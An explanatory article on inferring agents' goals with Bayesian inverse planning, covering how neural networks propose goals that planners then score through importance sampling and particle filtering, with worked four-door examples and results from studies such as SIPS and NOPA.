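# Combining neural networks with Bayesian inverse planning to infer the goals of several agents quickly

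## Inferring goals by simulating a planner, and why several agents make it slow

Goal inference means working out an agent's goals from its actions. The agent can be a person, a robot or a program. People do this all the time without noticing. For example, a driver who sees a pedestrian slow down at the kerb and turn her head guesses that she means to cross. Psychologists build computer models of goal inference to explain this ability, and engineers build them so that robots can help people or keep out of their way without first asking for instructions.

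Inverse planning is a well-studied method for inferring an agent's goals. The observer lists the goals the agent might have, simulates how an agent with each goal would behave, and favours the goals whose simulations resemble what the agent did. The method works well in small settings and gives answers a person can read, such as "she is heading for the door, with probability 0.9". But it is slow, because the number of simulations grows with the number of possible goals, and grows much faster when several agents act at once and take account of one another. A neural network can guess in a fraction of the time, and researchers have more recently tried combining the two, using a network to suggest goals and a planner to check them.

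### From goals to actions and back

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set out the version of the method that most later work builds on. They begin with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. An onlooker looks for something she could want that would make this sensible. They compare this to vision. Computer graphics produces an image from a scene, and vision infers the scene from the image. Similarly, planning produces actions from a goal, and the onlooker has to infer the goal from the actions.

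In the simplest case, a goal is a state of the world that the agent tries to bring about, such as standing at a certain door. A reward is more general. It assigns each situation and action a number for how good or bad it is for the agent, so "get to the door, and don't dawdle" becomes a positive number at the door and a small negative number for every step. A goal variable represents what the agent wants, either as a named goal or as the parameters of a reward. A planner is a procedure that takes a goal and a situation and returns how an agent with that goal would act. It is the main part of the observer's generative model, the full set of assumptions about how goals, beliefs and circumstances produce actions.

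Going backwards takes probability. The observer starts with a prior, P(goal), which is the probability of each goal before the agent has done anything. The planner supplies the likelihood, P(actions | goal), which is how probable the observed actions would be if the agent had that goal. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each goal once the actions are in:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) ÷ Σ P(actions | goal′) × P(goal′)

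The sum runs over every goal′ on the list and only makes the probabilities add up to one. All of these quantities also depend on the surroundings, such as where the walls are, which the observer can see.

What kind of planner should it be? One that returned only the single best action would give every other action a probability of zero, and then one stumble by the agent would rule out its true goal for good. Most models therefore use the Boltzmann rule, also called softmax, which makes better actions more likely without making worse ones impossible. If C(a, s, g) is the cost of the cheapest route to goal g that starts from situation s with action a, then

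P(a | s, g) = exp(−β × C(a, s, g)) ÷ Σ exp(−β × C(a′, s, g))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably the agent picks the cheap route. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it comes close to never making a mistake.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Reaching goal A takes 3 units of effort if it goes left and 5 if it goes right. For goal B, these numbers are reversed. With β = 1, an agent that wants A goes left with probability exp(−3) ÷ (exp(−3) + exp(−5)), which is 0.88, and an agent that wants B goes left with probability 0.12. If an observer starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely, seeing the agent go left raises the observer's probability for A to 0.88. If the agent goes left again at a second fork with the same numbers, that probability rises to 0.98. Each left turn multiplies the odds on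 A by about 7.4, and a right turn would divide them by the same amount. The result depends heavily on β. The first left turn would have raised the probability of A to only 0.62 at β = 0.25, but to 0.998 at β = 3.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in roughly this way. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through small mazes with three marked goals, and rated at chosen moments how likely each goal was. In one pair of mazes the dot took the same path around a wall, but one wall had a gap that led more directly to goal B. People who saw the gap gave B a lower probability while the dot was still rounding the wall. A planner needs no special rule to treat the unused route as evidence, because it compares the action taken with the actions available. The version of the model that best fitted these ratings also allowed the goal to change on the way.

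But the Boltzmann rule describes an agent that knows the best route and sometimes fails to take it, while real agents also plan badly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to a gem, when it needed to collect two other keys first. To account for such mistakes, the paper models the agent as a planner that searches only a limited distance ahead, acts, and then plans again. The likelihood then comes from this planner, and Bayes' rule is applied as before.

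### What it costs to score every hypothesis

Exact inference requires scoring every hypothesis in the space. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* that this takes on the order of G × B × T search steps, where G is the number of possible goals, B is the planning budget in search steps each time the agent moves, and T is the number of moves. The total grows only linearly with each factor, but G can be large. In their test, an observer watched someone stack lettered blocks and had to guess the word. Depending on the blocks, between 145 and 807 English words were possible. With 807 words, their budget of 100, and ten moves, the formula gives 807,000 search steps for one short scene.

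Better planners reduce B, but they don't shorten the list of goals. Older methods computed the value of every action in every situation before the observer could begin inferring goals. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) avoids this with an incremental search that computes values only for the situations and actions that come up.

The number of hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of agents, because each hypothesis has to name a goal for every agent. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) gives one of its agents 45 possible goals, one for each way to choose two blocks out of ten. Two such agents have 2,025 joint hypotheses, three have 91,125 and four have about 4.1 million. With a budget of 100 search steps per hypothesis at each move, three agents need about 91 million search steps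 over ten moves. Planning also takes more computation, because the planner may have to consider what the agents do together. If three agents each have five moves to choose from, there are 125 combinations at every step. The 2023 work on communicating agents limits these combinations by assuming that the human and the robot take turns.

If each agent's behaviour depends only on its own goal, the observer can score the goals separately, which takes 3 × 45 = 135 planner runs instead of 91,125. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to teams. Their observer watches four agents build stacks of blocks and must infer which of two teams each agent is on and what each team is building. There are six ways to assign the teams and 1,092 possible stacks per team, which makes 7,154,784 complete hypotheses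 at every step. They assume that a team's score does not depend on the other team's goal, so the score of a complete hypothesis is the sum of two team scores, and 13,104 team scores cover every case. Their search also skips any team assignment whose best possible total is too low to matter. At the last step, it built 10 complete hypotheses and ended with the same top ten as the exhaustive search.

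The saving in running time was smaller, a factor of 2.4 to 2.9, because the exhaustive baseline already shared the team scores. The teams also worked in separate areas, which makes the assumption easy to satisfy. So a large number of joint hypotheses does not necessarily make inference slow. The speed depends on whether the agents' goals refer to one another, as they do in the social cases that interest most researchers.

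### Helping, hindering and sharing a kitchen

Helping is the clearest example, because a helper has no fixed destination and what they do depends on what the other person wants. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) defines a social agent's reward as ρ times the reward it expects the other agent to get, minus the cost of its own action. The agent helps if ρ is positive and hinders if ρ is negative. To judge whether an agent is helping, the observer has to calculate how likely the agent's action would be as help with each goal the other agent might have, then add up these likelihoods, weighted by the probability of each goal.

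In their experiment, a large agent and a small one moved around a maze that held a flower and a tree. The large agent could push the small one and move a boulder. The small agent wanted either the flower or the tree, and the large agent wanted one of these or wanted to help or hinder the small agent, which made eight combinations of goals. The model also averaged over several settings of the reward, but the number of hypotheses is still tiny. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023), which later rebuilt the same world to generate animations, enumerates 30 in all. The reasoning is also shallow, because the large agent models the small one but neither does nested inference, where an agent infers what another agent is inferring about it.

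Twenty adults judged the large agent's goal at 96 points in the videos. The model's probabilities correlated with their average judgments at r = 0.83. Ullman and colleagues compared it with a regression that had no planner and went straight from ten visual cues (such as the distance to each object) to a goal. The regression reached 0.77 overall but was poor at telling help from hindrance, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.73 for inverse planning. When they fitted the regression to the videos without a boulder and tested it on those with one, its correlation fell to 0.42. Inverse planning also disagreed with people at times. In one scene the large agent nudged the small one a step towards the flower and then wandered off to the tree. People took this as help, but the model did not, because the small agent was nearly there anyway and the nudge took effort.

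*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) puts inverse planning inside the agents. Its method, Bayesian Delegation, is for cooks who share a kitchen and cannot talk. Each hypothesis is an allocation of sub-tasks to cooks. With two cooks and two sub-tasks there are four allocations, two in which the cooks do different sub-tasks and two in which both do the same one. Each cook multiplies a prior over allocations by the Boltzmann likelihood of everyone's moves so far, picks the most probable allocation and plans its own next move to fit. The prior rules out sub-tasks that nobody can start yet and favours those that are quick to finish.

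Two such cooks finished a recipe in 35.3 time steps on average, against 71.1 for cooks that took whichever sub-task they could complete fastest. Cooks with the same prior that never updated their beliefs needed 37.6 steps, and cooks that updated from a uniform prior needed 50.4, so most of the improvement with two cooks came from the well-chosen prior. Updating mattered more with three cooks, who needed 34.5 steps with it and 41.3 without it. The number of allocations is the number of available sub-tasks raised to the power of the number of cooks, and Wang and colleagues expect larger groups to need other mechanisms, such as norms and conventions.

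### Going straight from behaviour to a prediction

The one real advantage of the cue-based regression in the helping experiment was that it took little computation, since it needed no simulation once fitted. A neural network is the same kind of mapping but far more capable. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced one, called ToMnet, built to predict what agents will do. The name comes from theory of mind, the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and wants to others.

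ToMnet has three parts. A character net turns each of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers, and the sum of these lists describes what the agent is generally like. A mental state net similarly summarizes the current episode so far. A prediction net takes both descriptions and the present situation, and returns probabilities for the agent's next move, which object it will end up taking, and where it will spend its time. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the three nets together on many different agents, so that ToMnet would get better at predicting a new agent's behavior from little data. In one test, agents with different preferences moved around 11 by 11 grids containing four objects. From one past episode, ToMnet could predict which object an agent would go for in a grid ToMnet had not seen.

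They chose a network largely for speed, since an observer has to keep up with the agent it is watching. Training a network once so that later inferences are fast is called amortization. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) reviews its use across statistics. In the parameter-estimation problems it covers, training takes minutes to hours, and each estimate afterwards is typically at least a hundred times faster than with classical methods. Amortization saves time overall only if the same kind of question comes up often enough. If training takes as long as 10,000 runs of the slow method, the network has to answer a little over 10,000 questions before it saves any time. Goal inference often meets this condition because the observer infers the agent's goal again after every move.

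Unlike an inverse planner, ToMnet does not have to represent what the agent wants as a separate quantity. When the agents were simple and the network described each one with only two numbers, a plot of those numbers made the preferred object easy to identify. More complicated agents needed a longer description, and Rabinowitz and colleagues could find no structure in it until they changed the training to compress it. ToMnet also depends on the agents it was trained on. When it was trained on one type of agent and tested on another, its predictions got worse because it had been fitted to the first type's behavior. An inverse planner can also be wrong about an agent, but its assumptions about goals, costs and β are explicit, so someone can find and change them. Each agent in the ToMnet experiments was alone in its grid. Rabinowitz and colleagues call the extension to several agents simple,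 but they did not test it.

Jha and colleagues describe a choice between fast networks and robust reasoning with a model, and they want both speed and robustness. A network might take the behaviour of three agents as input and propose a handful of the 91,125 joint hypotheses. A planner could then score only those, using an importance weight to correct for how likely the network was to propose each one. This might keep most of the network's speed and still produce a goal that a person can read and a planner has checked.

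## How a network's guess is corrected by the planner's score

A network that guesses goals will make mistakes, and often nobody knows beforehand which ones. Importance sampling, a statistical technique, lets an observer use the guesses anyway. The observer samples goals from the network and runs the planner for each one to find how probable the observed actions would be under that goal. Each goal then gets a weight, and dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities. The weights compensate for the network's errors because a goal that the network proposes too often counts for less each time it is sampled.

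### Four doors

Suppose a woman is crossing a hall with four doors, A, B, C and D, and the observer initially thinks she is equally likely to want any of them. She takes a few steps. According to the planner, these steps have probability 0.40 if she wants A, 0.20 if she wants B, 0.04 if she wants C and 0.16 if she wants D. Multiplying each probability by the prior of 0.25 gives 0.10, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.04. Dividing these by their sum, 0.20, gives a posterior of 0.50 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.20 for D. Exact inference like this is enough for four doors, but the example is small enough to compare a sampled answer with the exact one.

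Now suppose a network takes the same steps as input and proposes A with probability 0.2, B with 0.6, C with 0.1 and D with 0.1. That is far too much B. The importance weight of a proposed goal g is

w(g) = P(g, actions) ÷ Q(g | actions)

where P(g, actions) is the prior times the likelihood, and Q(g | actions) is the probability with which the network proposes g. In 100 proposals, the numbers come out like this on average:

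| Door | P(door, actions) | Q | Weight of one proposal | Proposals | Total weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.083 | 60 | 5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 10 | 4 | 0.20 |

The shares in the last column equal the exact posterior, even though the network proposed B three times as often as A. The planner needs to run only once for each different door, so the 60 copies of B require no more planning than one.

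It is easy to forget to divide by the network's probability for each proposal, since it seems natural to score proposals by how well they explain the actions and then add up the scores. Without the division, the network's probabilities act as an unintended prior. The results here would be A 0.36, B 0.55, C 0.02 and D 0.07, which wrongly makes B the most likely door.

### Why dividing works, and when it cannot

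Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019), in *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*, give the general derivation, which is short when the goals form a list. Over many proposals, door g comes up a fraction Q(g | actions) of the time and brings the weight w(g) each time. Its average contribution per proposal is therefore

Q(g | actions) × P(g, actions) ÷ Q(g | actions) = P(g, actions)

and Q has cancelled out. Adding up the contributions of all the doors gives P(actions), which is 0.20 here, and dividing P(g, actions) by P(actions) is Bayes' rule. So as the number of proposals grows, any two networks lead to the same answer, however different their guesses. They differ only in how many proposals they need to get close to it.

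The cancellation requires only coverage, meaning that the network must give some probability to every goal that could be true. If Q is zero for door A, the network never samples A, so reweighting can't restore it. The other three doors then share all the probability, and B becomes the most likely at 0.50, followed by D at 0.40 and C at 0.10. Drawing more samples doesn't help, and nothing in the resulting posterior shows that a door is missing. The average weight does fall from 0.20 to 0.10, but to notice this the observer would need to know the correct average, which requires a sum over all the goals.

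A very small probability satisfies the condition but can still make the estimate inaccurate. If the network proposes A once in a thousand times, about 90% of runs with 100 proposals miss it entirely and give it a share of 0. When A does come up, its weight is 0.10 ÷ 0.001 = 100, against a total of about 10 for everything else, so its share jumps to about 0.91. The correct share is 0.50. One safeguard is to draw a tenth of the proposals uniformly from the full list of goals. With four doors, this gives A a probability of at least 0.025. With 807 goals, it guarantees each one only about 0.0001, which is too small to help much in practice.

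Evidence can overcome a goal's low prior, but it can't help a goal that the sampler hasn't proposed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built this problem into one of their block-stacking scenes, where the word was "chump" but the order of the moves made "jump" and "hump" look likely. With two particles (hypotheses kept by the algorithm), their sampler mostly missed "chump" until the last step, as did most of the human participants. Exact inference, which included "chump" from the start, gave it a noticeable probability two steps earlier, despite the uncommon word's low prior.

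The observer also has to know Q, which is hard to calculate for some proposers. The sampler for the block-stacking task sometimes picks one of the stacked towers at random and completes it into a word. The probability of proposing a word is then a sum over all the towers the sampler could have started from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead divide by the probability of the word given the tower the sampler picked. This gives the right weight on average, as long as every tower could have led to that word.

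### Weighting, filtering and leaving the answer unscored

Other ways of combining a network with a planner are easy to confuse with importance weighting, but they give different answers in the four-door example.

| What the observer does with the proposals | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights each one by P ÷ Q | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Rejects C and counts the others equally | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.11 |
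| Accepts the network's probabilities unscored | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In filtering, the planner's score is used only to keep or reject each proposal. Suppose the woman's steps don't fit the planned route to C, so the observer rejects C. The remaining doors keep the network's proportions, and B's probability is even higher than before. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of filter for a household helper. It rejects a proposed goal when the person's action is not in the plan predicted for that goal, and counts the remaining proposals equally. A gentler filter might keep each proposal with a probability equal to its likelihood. This gives 0.36, 0.55, 0.02 and 0.07, the same numbers as weighting without the division.

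Filtering is exact if it accepts each proposal with a probability proportional to its importance weight. The observer would keep every A, one in six Bs, one in five Cs and four in five Ds. On average, this leaves 40 of the 100 proposals: 20 for A, 10 for B, 2 for C and 8 for D. This method, called rejection sampling, needs an upper limit on the weights in advance and discards proposals that the planner has already scored. Dividing out the network's probability is the step that matters, and both weighting and filtering can be done with or without it.

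If the observer accepts the network's answer without scoring it, no planner checks that answer. This is also true of networks trained through a game solver, because the solver shapes the network during training but does not score its later answers. Such a network may be very good, but if it gives B a probability of 0.60, the observer has no second calculation that could show A to be the better explanation.

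### Training on simulated episodes

An observer with a generative model can produce its own training data. It draws a goal from the prior, runs the planner to get the actions of an agent with that goal, and stores the goal with the actions. The network then learns to infer the goal from the actions. Paige and Wood (2016), in *Inference Networks for Sequential Monte Carlo in Graphical Models*, trained proposal networks this way before seeing any real data. Le, Baydin and Wood (2016), in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, extended the idea to models written as arbitrary programs, where the number of random choices can vary from run to run. They called this kind of amortization inference compilation, by analogy with compiling a program, because training turns a description of how data arise into a network that helps infer what produced the data.

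The training minimizes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it runs from the true posterior to the network's distribution:

KL = Σ P(g | actions) × ln(P(g | actions) ÷ Q(g | actions))

The sum runs over the goals and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Le and colleagues avoid having to compute the posterior, which is what the observer is trying to find, by averaging the sum over simulated episodes. This average equals the average of −ln Q(true goal | actions) plus a constant that does not depend on the network. The network can therefore be trained on −ln Q alone, which requires only the true goal, and that is known for each simulated episode. If the simulated woman wanted A and the network gave A a probability of 0.2, the penalty −ln Q is 1.61. At 0.01 it is 4.61, and it grows without limit as the probability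 approaches zero.

The direction of the divergence matters because training penalises the network most heavily for ruling out a goal that turns out to be true, and so favours guesses that are spread out. The reverse divergence, from the network to the posterior, multiplies each term by Q, so a goal that the network never proposes adds nothing to it. If a network put all its probability on door A, the reverse divergence would be only 0.69, while the divergence used in training would be infinite. A network flexible enough to match the posterior exactly would do so under either measure. When it can't, as Naesseth and colleagues explain, the reverse divergence encourages a proposal more concentrated than the posterior, which is the wrong kind of error for importance sampling. *Neural Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo* (2015) had used the divergence from the posterior to the network for the same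 reason.

The network can overfit the simulator, even though an endless supply of new episodes keeps it from overfitting a fixed training set. Le and colleagues showed this with captchas, the images of distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. They wrote generators for seven styles of captcha and trained on about 16 million simulated examples. On new images from the same generators, their system read between 91.0% and 99.9% correctly, depending on the style, in under a tenth of a second each. On real images from Wikipedia and Facebook, it initially read fewer than 10% correctly. This rose to 81% for Wikipedia and 42% for Facebook after they adjusted the generators' assumptions about font size and noise.

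The weights divide by Q, which corrects for differences between the network and the model but not between the model and real people. If the planner is wrong about how people act, the scores are wrong too, and a network trained on the planner's episodes will tend to make the same mistake. Le and colleagues advise that if the model has to be wrong, it should be too broad rather than too narrow.

### How many proposals are enough

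The usual measure of how well the proposals are working is the effective sample size. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, define it as the number of samples drawn directly from the posterior that would give an equally accurate estimate. Calculating this exactly is rarely possible, so most people use an approximation:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

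The effective sample size equals the number of proposals when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares this to an opinion poll, where each person's vote should carry about the same weight.

For the four doors, the 100 proposals have a total weight of 20 and their squared weights add up to about 7.12, so the effective sample size is 400 ÷ 7.12, or about 56. If the observer had no network and guessed uniformly, with 25 proposals for each door, the weights would be 0.40, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.16, and the effective sample size would be about 70. This network is worse than uniform guessing because it puts 60 proposals on a door with a quarter of the probability and only 20 on the door with half of it.

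The effective sample size can be high even when the most probable hypothesis is missing. Suppose another network proposes B, C and D with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and never proposes A, the most probable door. Every proposal then has a weight of 0.1, and the effective sample size is 100 out of 100. Elvira and colleagues count this among the faults of the approximation, which depends only on the weights and not on which hypotheses have them.

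Uniform guessing did well because there were only four doors. With 807 possible words, ten uniform guesses include the true word about 1.2% of the time. A general result in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) explains the difference. Under conditions that often hold in large problems, importance sampling needs about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence that the training minimizes. With many fewer, the estimate is likely to be poor. If the actions leave only one of the 807 words plausible, the divergence from the posterior to a uniform guess is ln 807, so uniform guessing needs about 807 samples. If four words remain equally plausible, it needs about 200. Uniform guessing therefore gets less efficient as the evidence gets better. Paige and Wood make the same point about proposals drawn from the prior, which can become arbitrarily inefficient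 when the observations are very informative.

The result also gives the training loss a practical meaning, because lowering the divergence by 0.69 roughly halves the number of proposals needed. Other analyses use the chi-square divergence, which is based on squared weights. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) sets the sample size using this divergence plus one, which is approximately the number of proposals divided by the effective sample size. For the four doors, this quantity is 1.78 with the network and 1.42 with uniform guessing. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that exp(KL) is never larger than this quantity but can be far smaller, because squaring lets a few huge weights dominate. For the four doors, exp(KL) is 1.41 with the network and 1.25 with uniform guessing, so uniform guessing does better on both measures.

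Jha and colleagues trained a network on simulated episodes to propose one of 45 goals. Its accuracy was only about 17%, compared with about 2% for a uniform guess. After weighting, a handful of the network's proposals gave results comparable to exact inference, while the same number of uniform proposals did much worse. They conclude that the network need not be very accurate as long as it beats uniform guessing. If the actions point to a single goal and the network proposes that goal with probability 0.17, about six proposals are enough (1 ÷ 0.17). Accuracy is only a rough guide, since the number of proposals needed depends on the probability the network gives to each plausible goal, including the ones it ranks second or third.

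If a network guesses the goals of three agents separately and gives each true goal a probability of 0.17, it proposes the correct combination, out of 91,125, about once in 200 proposals (0.17³). That is far fewer proposals than checking every combination would take, but the number needed still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

With very few samples, the estimate has a systematic error as well as a random one. If there is only one proposal, dividing its weight by the total always gives 1, whatever the planner's score. Averaged over many runs, the observer would therefore report 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, which are the network's own probabilities with no correction from the planner. With two proposals, the average is 0.30 for A and 0.47 for B, so B is still ahead. With ten, A averages about 0.46, and with 100 it is within half a percentage point of the correct 0.50. Elvira and colleagues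 explain that this bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ N, where N is the number of proposals. The random error shrinks more slowly, as 1 ÷ √N, so the bias becomes unimportant when N is large. It can matter in hybrids, which get their speed from keeping N small.

The block-stacking experiments show both random error and bias. With the faster of two planner settings, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that their sampler gave the true word an average probability of 0.177 with two particles and 0.178 with 50. The standard deviation fell from 0.218 to 0.049, so the extra particles made the estimates more consistent but not more accurate. Exact inference with the same planner gave the true word a probability of 0.153. The sampler gave it a higher average probability even with 50 particles, probably because its proposals favour words that continue the letters already stacked, which was often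 a good guess in these scenes. In scenes where that guess is wrong, the same bias could lower the true word's probability.

### Following an agent as it moves

Agents keep moving after the observer's first inference, and starting again after every step wastes earlier work. Sequential Monte Carlo, also known as particle filtering, avoids this by carrying a set of weighted particles forward in time. When a new action comes in, the algorithm multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of that action under the particle's goal and plan.

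Reweighting alone soon fails because small differences multiply. In a demonstration by Naesseth and colleagues with five particles, one held nearly all the weight after six steps. To fix this, the algorithm resamples. It draws a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to their weights, then makes the weights equal. Promising hypotheses get several copies, and poor ones tend to disappear. Resampling also adds random error, so a common rule is to do it only when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles. The network for the four doors, with an effective sample size of 56 out of 100, is just above that limit. Resampling returns the effective sample size to its maximum even if all the particles are copies of one bad guess.

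Resampling can also permanently eliminate a goal. Suppose the observer has the correct posterior for the four doors and resamples ten particles from it. Door C has a probability of 0.05, so there is about a 60% chance that no particle for C survives. The woman then turns sharply, and her next steps have probability 0.9 if she wants C and 0.02 if she wants any other door. The probability of C should rise to 0.70, but if no particle for C survived, the observer's estimate stays at zero however long she walks towards that door.

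The algorithm must therefore refresh the particles with new hypotheses. Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the 2020 algorithm of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, starts with particles sampled from the prior. After resampling, it proposes a new goal for some of them, favoring goals close to the agent's current position. It accepts or rejects each change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which compares how well the old and new hypotheses explain the observations and corrects for how likely each was to be proposed. This step can bring back goals that had dropped out.

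Their 2024 version runs the proposer at every step. It samples N new goals, weights each one against everything the agent has done so far, and updates the weights of the old particles using only the latest action. It then resamples the combined set down to N and merges duplicates. In one illustration, the sampler proposes "pink" based on the stacked letters. The agent then puts a "t" on top of the "p", a poor move for anyone spelling "pink", and the word loses most of its weight and drops out. Because the method weights every new goal against the whole history, the work can grow with the square of the number of steps, although reusing earlier calculations keeps it closer to linear in practice.

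At every step, Jha and colleagues sample new proposals for the whole episode and weight them from the beginning, rather than carrying particles forward. This worked better in their experiments than sequential Monte Carlo. Their network's guesses improve greatly as it receives more of the agent's actions, so particles from the first few moves are often not worth keeping.

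## Proposing goals for an agent that a helper or observer is watching

Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the 2020 algorithm of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, saves computation by reusing partial plans. Each particle holds a goal and part of a plan for reaching it. The observer predicts the agent's next move from this plan with almost no computation, then compares the prediction with what the agent did. The planner runs again only when the plan runs out or doesn't cover the current situation.

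The planner is a randomized form of A*, a standard search method that explores the most promising routes first. SIPS sets a random limit on how many situations each search can examine. This limit averages 38 with the settings used in the main tests.

Short plans like these explain some behaviour that the Boltzmann rule handles badly. In one maze, an agent picked up a key, which made a yellow gem look like its goal, and later turned back for a second key that it needed to reach a blue gem. A Boltzmann observer still favoured the yellow gem after the turn, because the rule treats undoing an earlier move as fairly likely. SIPS switched to the blue gem, much as people did. Over ten trajectories, six of them with mistakes or failures, the probabilities from SIPS correlated with the average judgments of eight people at r = 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann observer.

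SIPS still depends on having roughly the right planner. In a block-stacking task with five possible words, it ranked the true word first in 87% of cases when the agent was three-quarters of the way through and planned as the observer assumed. The rate fell to 43% when the agent used a cruder estimate of its distance from the goal, and was 73% when people did the stacking.

The four domains in these tests had between 3 and 20 goals, and SIPS ran with 10 particles for each goal. The main results come from runs without the step that proposes new goals, since every goal was included from the start. They therefore show that incremental planning works, but not that a few well-chosen proposals can replace a full list of goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name the restriction to finite sets of goals as a limitation.

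Mann (2021), a SIPS co-author, tried replacing the search with a neural network in the master's thesis *Neural Bayesian goal inference for symbolic planning domains*. When the training episodes resembled the test episodes, the network was about as accurate as SIPS late in an episode and took far less time per inference. It was less accurate early on, and also when the test episodes were less like the training ones. Accuracy late in an episode is of limited use to a helper, because most of the task is already over. Mann suggested using the network to generate proposals within SIPS, which might keep the accuracy of planning and gain some of the network's speed.

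### A helper that keeps twenty guesses

NOPA (Neurally-guided Online Probabilistic Assistance), the household helper of Puig and colleagues, combines a network and a planner in roughly this way. They tested it on their own Online Watch-And-Help challenge, which takes place in simulated apartments. A main agent carries out one of five kinds of household task, and a helper that knows neither the goal nor the kind of task watches and tries to get the task done sooner.

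| Task | What can vary | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Set the table | One to three places, the type of glass, which table | 12 |
| Load the dishwasher | Three to seven items of four types | 315 |
| Stock the fridge | Three to seven items of four types | 315 |
| Prepare a meal | One to three portions, the dessert, where to put it | 18 |
| Get snacks | Nothing | 1 |

That makes 661 goals. Ten particles for each, as in the SIPS tests, would come to 6,610. NOPA keeps at most 20, and works as follows:

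1. A goal proposal network takes the first state of the apartment and the current one, and returns a probability distribution over goals. The helper samples 20 goals from it.
2. For each goal, a planner searches for the main agent's next 15 steps. A particle is one goal together with one such plan.
3. When the main agent acts, the helper looks for that action in every particle's plan and drops the particles that lack it.
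4. If no particles remain, or 15 steps have passed, the helper samples 20 new goals from the latest state.

Puig and colleagues designed the network to ignore everything that happened between the first state and the current one. They trained it on episodes in which the main agent worked alone, and a helper changes the order in which things happen. But a difference between the two states, such as two forks now being on the table, means much the same thing whoever moved the forks.

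The helper then chooses a subgoal, such as getting a plate onto the kitchen table. Its value is

value = p × max(L_M − L_H, 0) − L_H − 5 × (extra disturbance)

where p is the fraction of particles whose goal or plan includes the subgoal, L_M is the number of steps the main agent would need to reach it, and L_H is the number the helper would need. The last term penalizes moving things away from where they started, which encourages the helper to put back objects that turn out to be unnecessary. If L_M is 30 and L_H is 10, the first two terms come to 20p − 10, so the subgoal is worth pursuing only if p is above 0.5.

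A helper that keeps whole plans, and not only goals, can help while it is still unsure of the goal. It may not know which table the main agent is setting, but every plan may have the agent holding two plates at some point. Handing over the plates is then a safe way to help.

### What NOPA's particle counts mean

Under the stated model, the fraction p isn't a posterior probability, because NOPA never divides by the probability with which the network proposed each goal. Suppose that someone is setting a table and that 12 of the 20 sampled goals involve the kitchen table and 8 the coffee table. The person fetches a plate, which all 20 plans include, so NOPA gives the kitchen table a probability of 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. But the task generator picks the two tables equally often, so if fetching a plate fits both equally well, the posterior is 0.5. With the step counts above, putting a plate on the kitchen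 table looks worthwhile at only one of these two probabilities.

Leaving out the division is partly justified. The network's output already takes the current state into account, so if it were exactly the posterior at the moment of sampling, the helper would only have to account for later actions. The filter does this roughly. Several particles can share a goal but have different plans, so the fraction of them that survives estimates how probable the goal makes the action. NOPA's counts are therefore close to the posterior of an observer whose prior is the network's output. But if the network is wrong about the relative probability of two goals that both fit the actions, nothing in the algorithm corrects the error.

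The counts can also overstate certainty. If 19 of the 20 particles fail the filter, p is 1 for everything in the remaining particle's goal. The helper then acts as if it knew the goal, although that particle may have passed only because its plan happened to contain a common action. This overconfidence lasts until that particle fails too or the 15 steps end.

### How much the helper helped

Puig and colleagues trained the network on 6,000 episodes from five apartments and tested the helper on 100 episodes in two others. They measured speedup, which is the number of steps the main agent needs alone divided by the number it needs with help, minus one. A helper that knew the true goal reached 1.29, so the task took about 44% of the steps the main agent needed alone. NOPA had the highest speedup of the helpers that had to infer the goal, but the paper shows it only in a bar chart, with no number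 in the text.

Removing either half of the hybrid made it worse. Goal inference was much less accurate when uniform proposals replaced the network's. This is unsurprising, because 20 uniform guesses from 661 goals include the right one only about 3% of the time, though a partly correct goal can still help. Without the planner's check, the helper took much longer to reach a fairly high accuracy, and the speedup dropped significantly. Relying on the network's single most probable goal was also worse than keeping many proposals, especially when the network had trained on only 300 episodes. So the planner's check is useful even though it doesn't produce correct probabilities, because it removes many of the network's bad guesses early, when there is plenty of work left to share.

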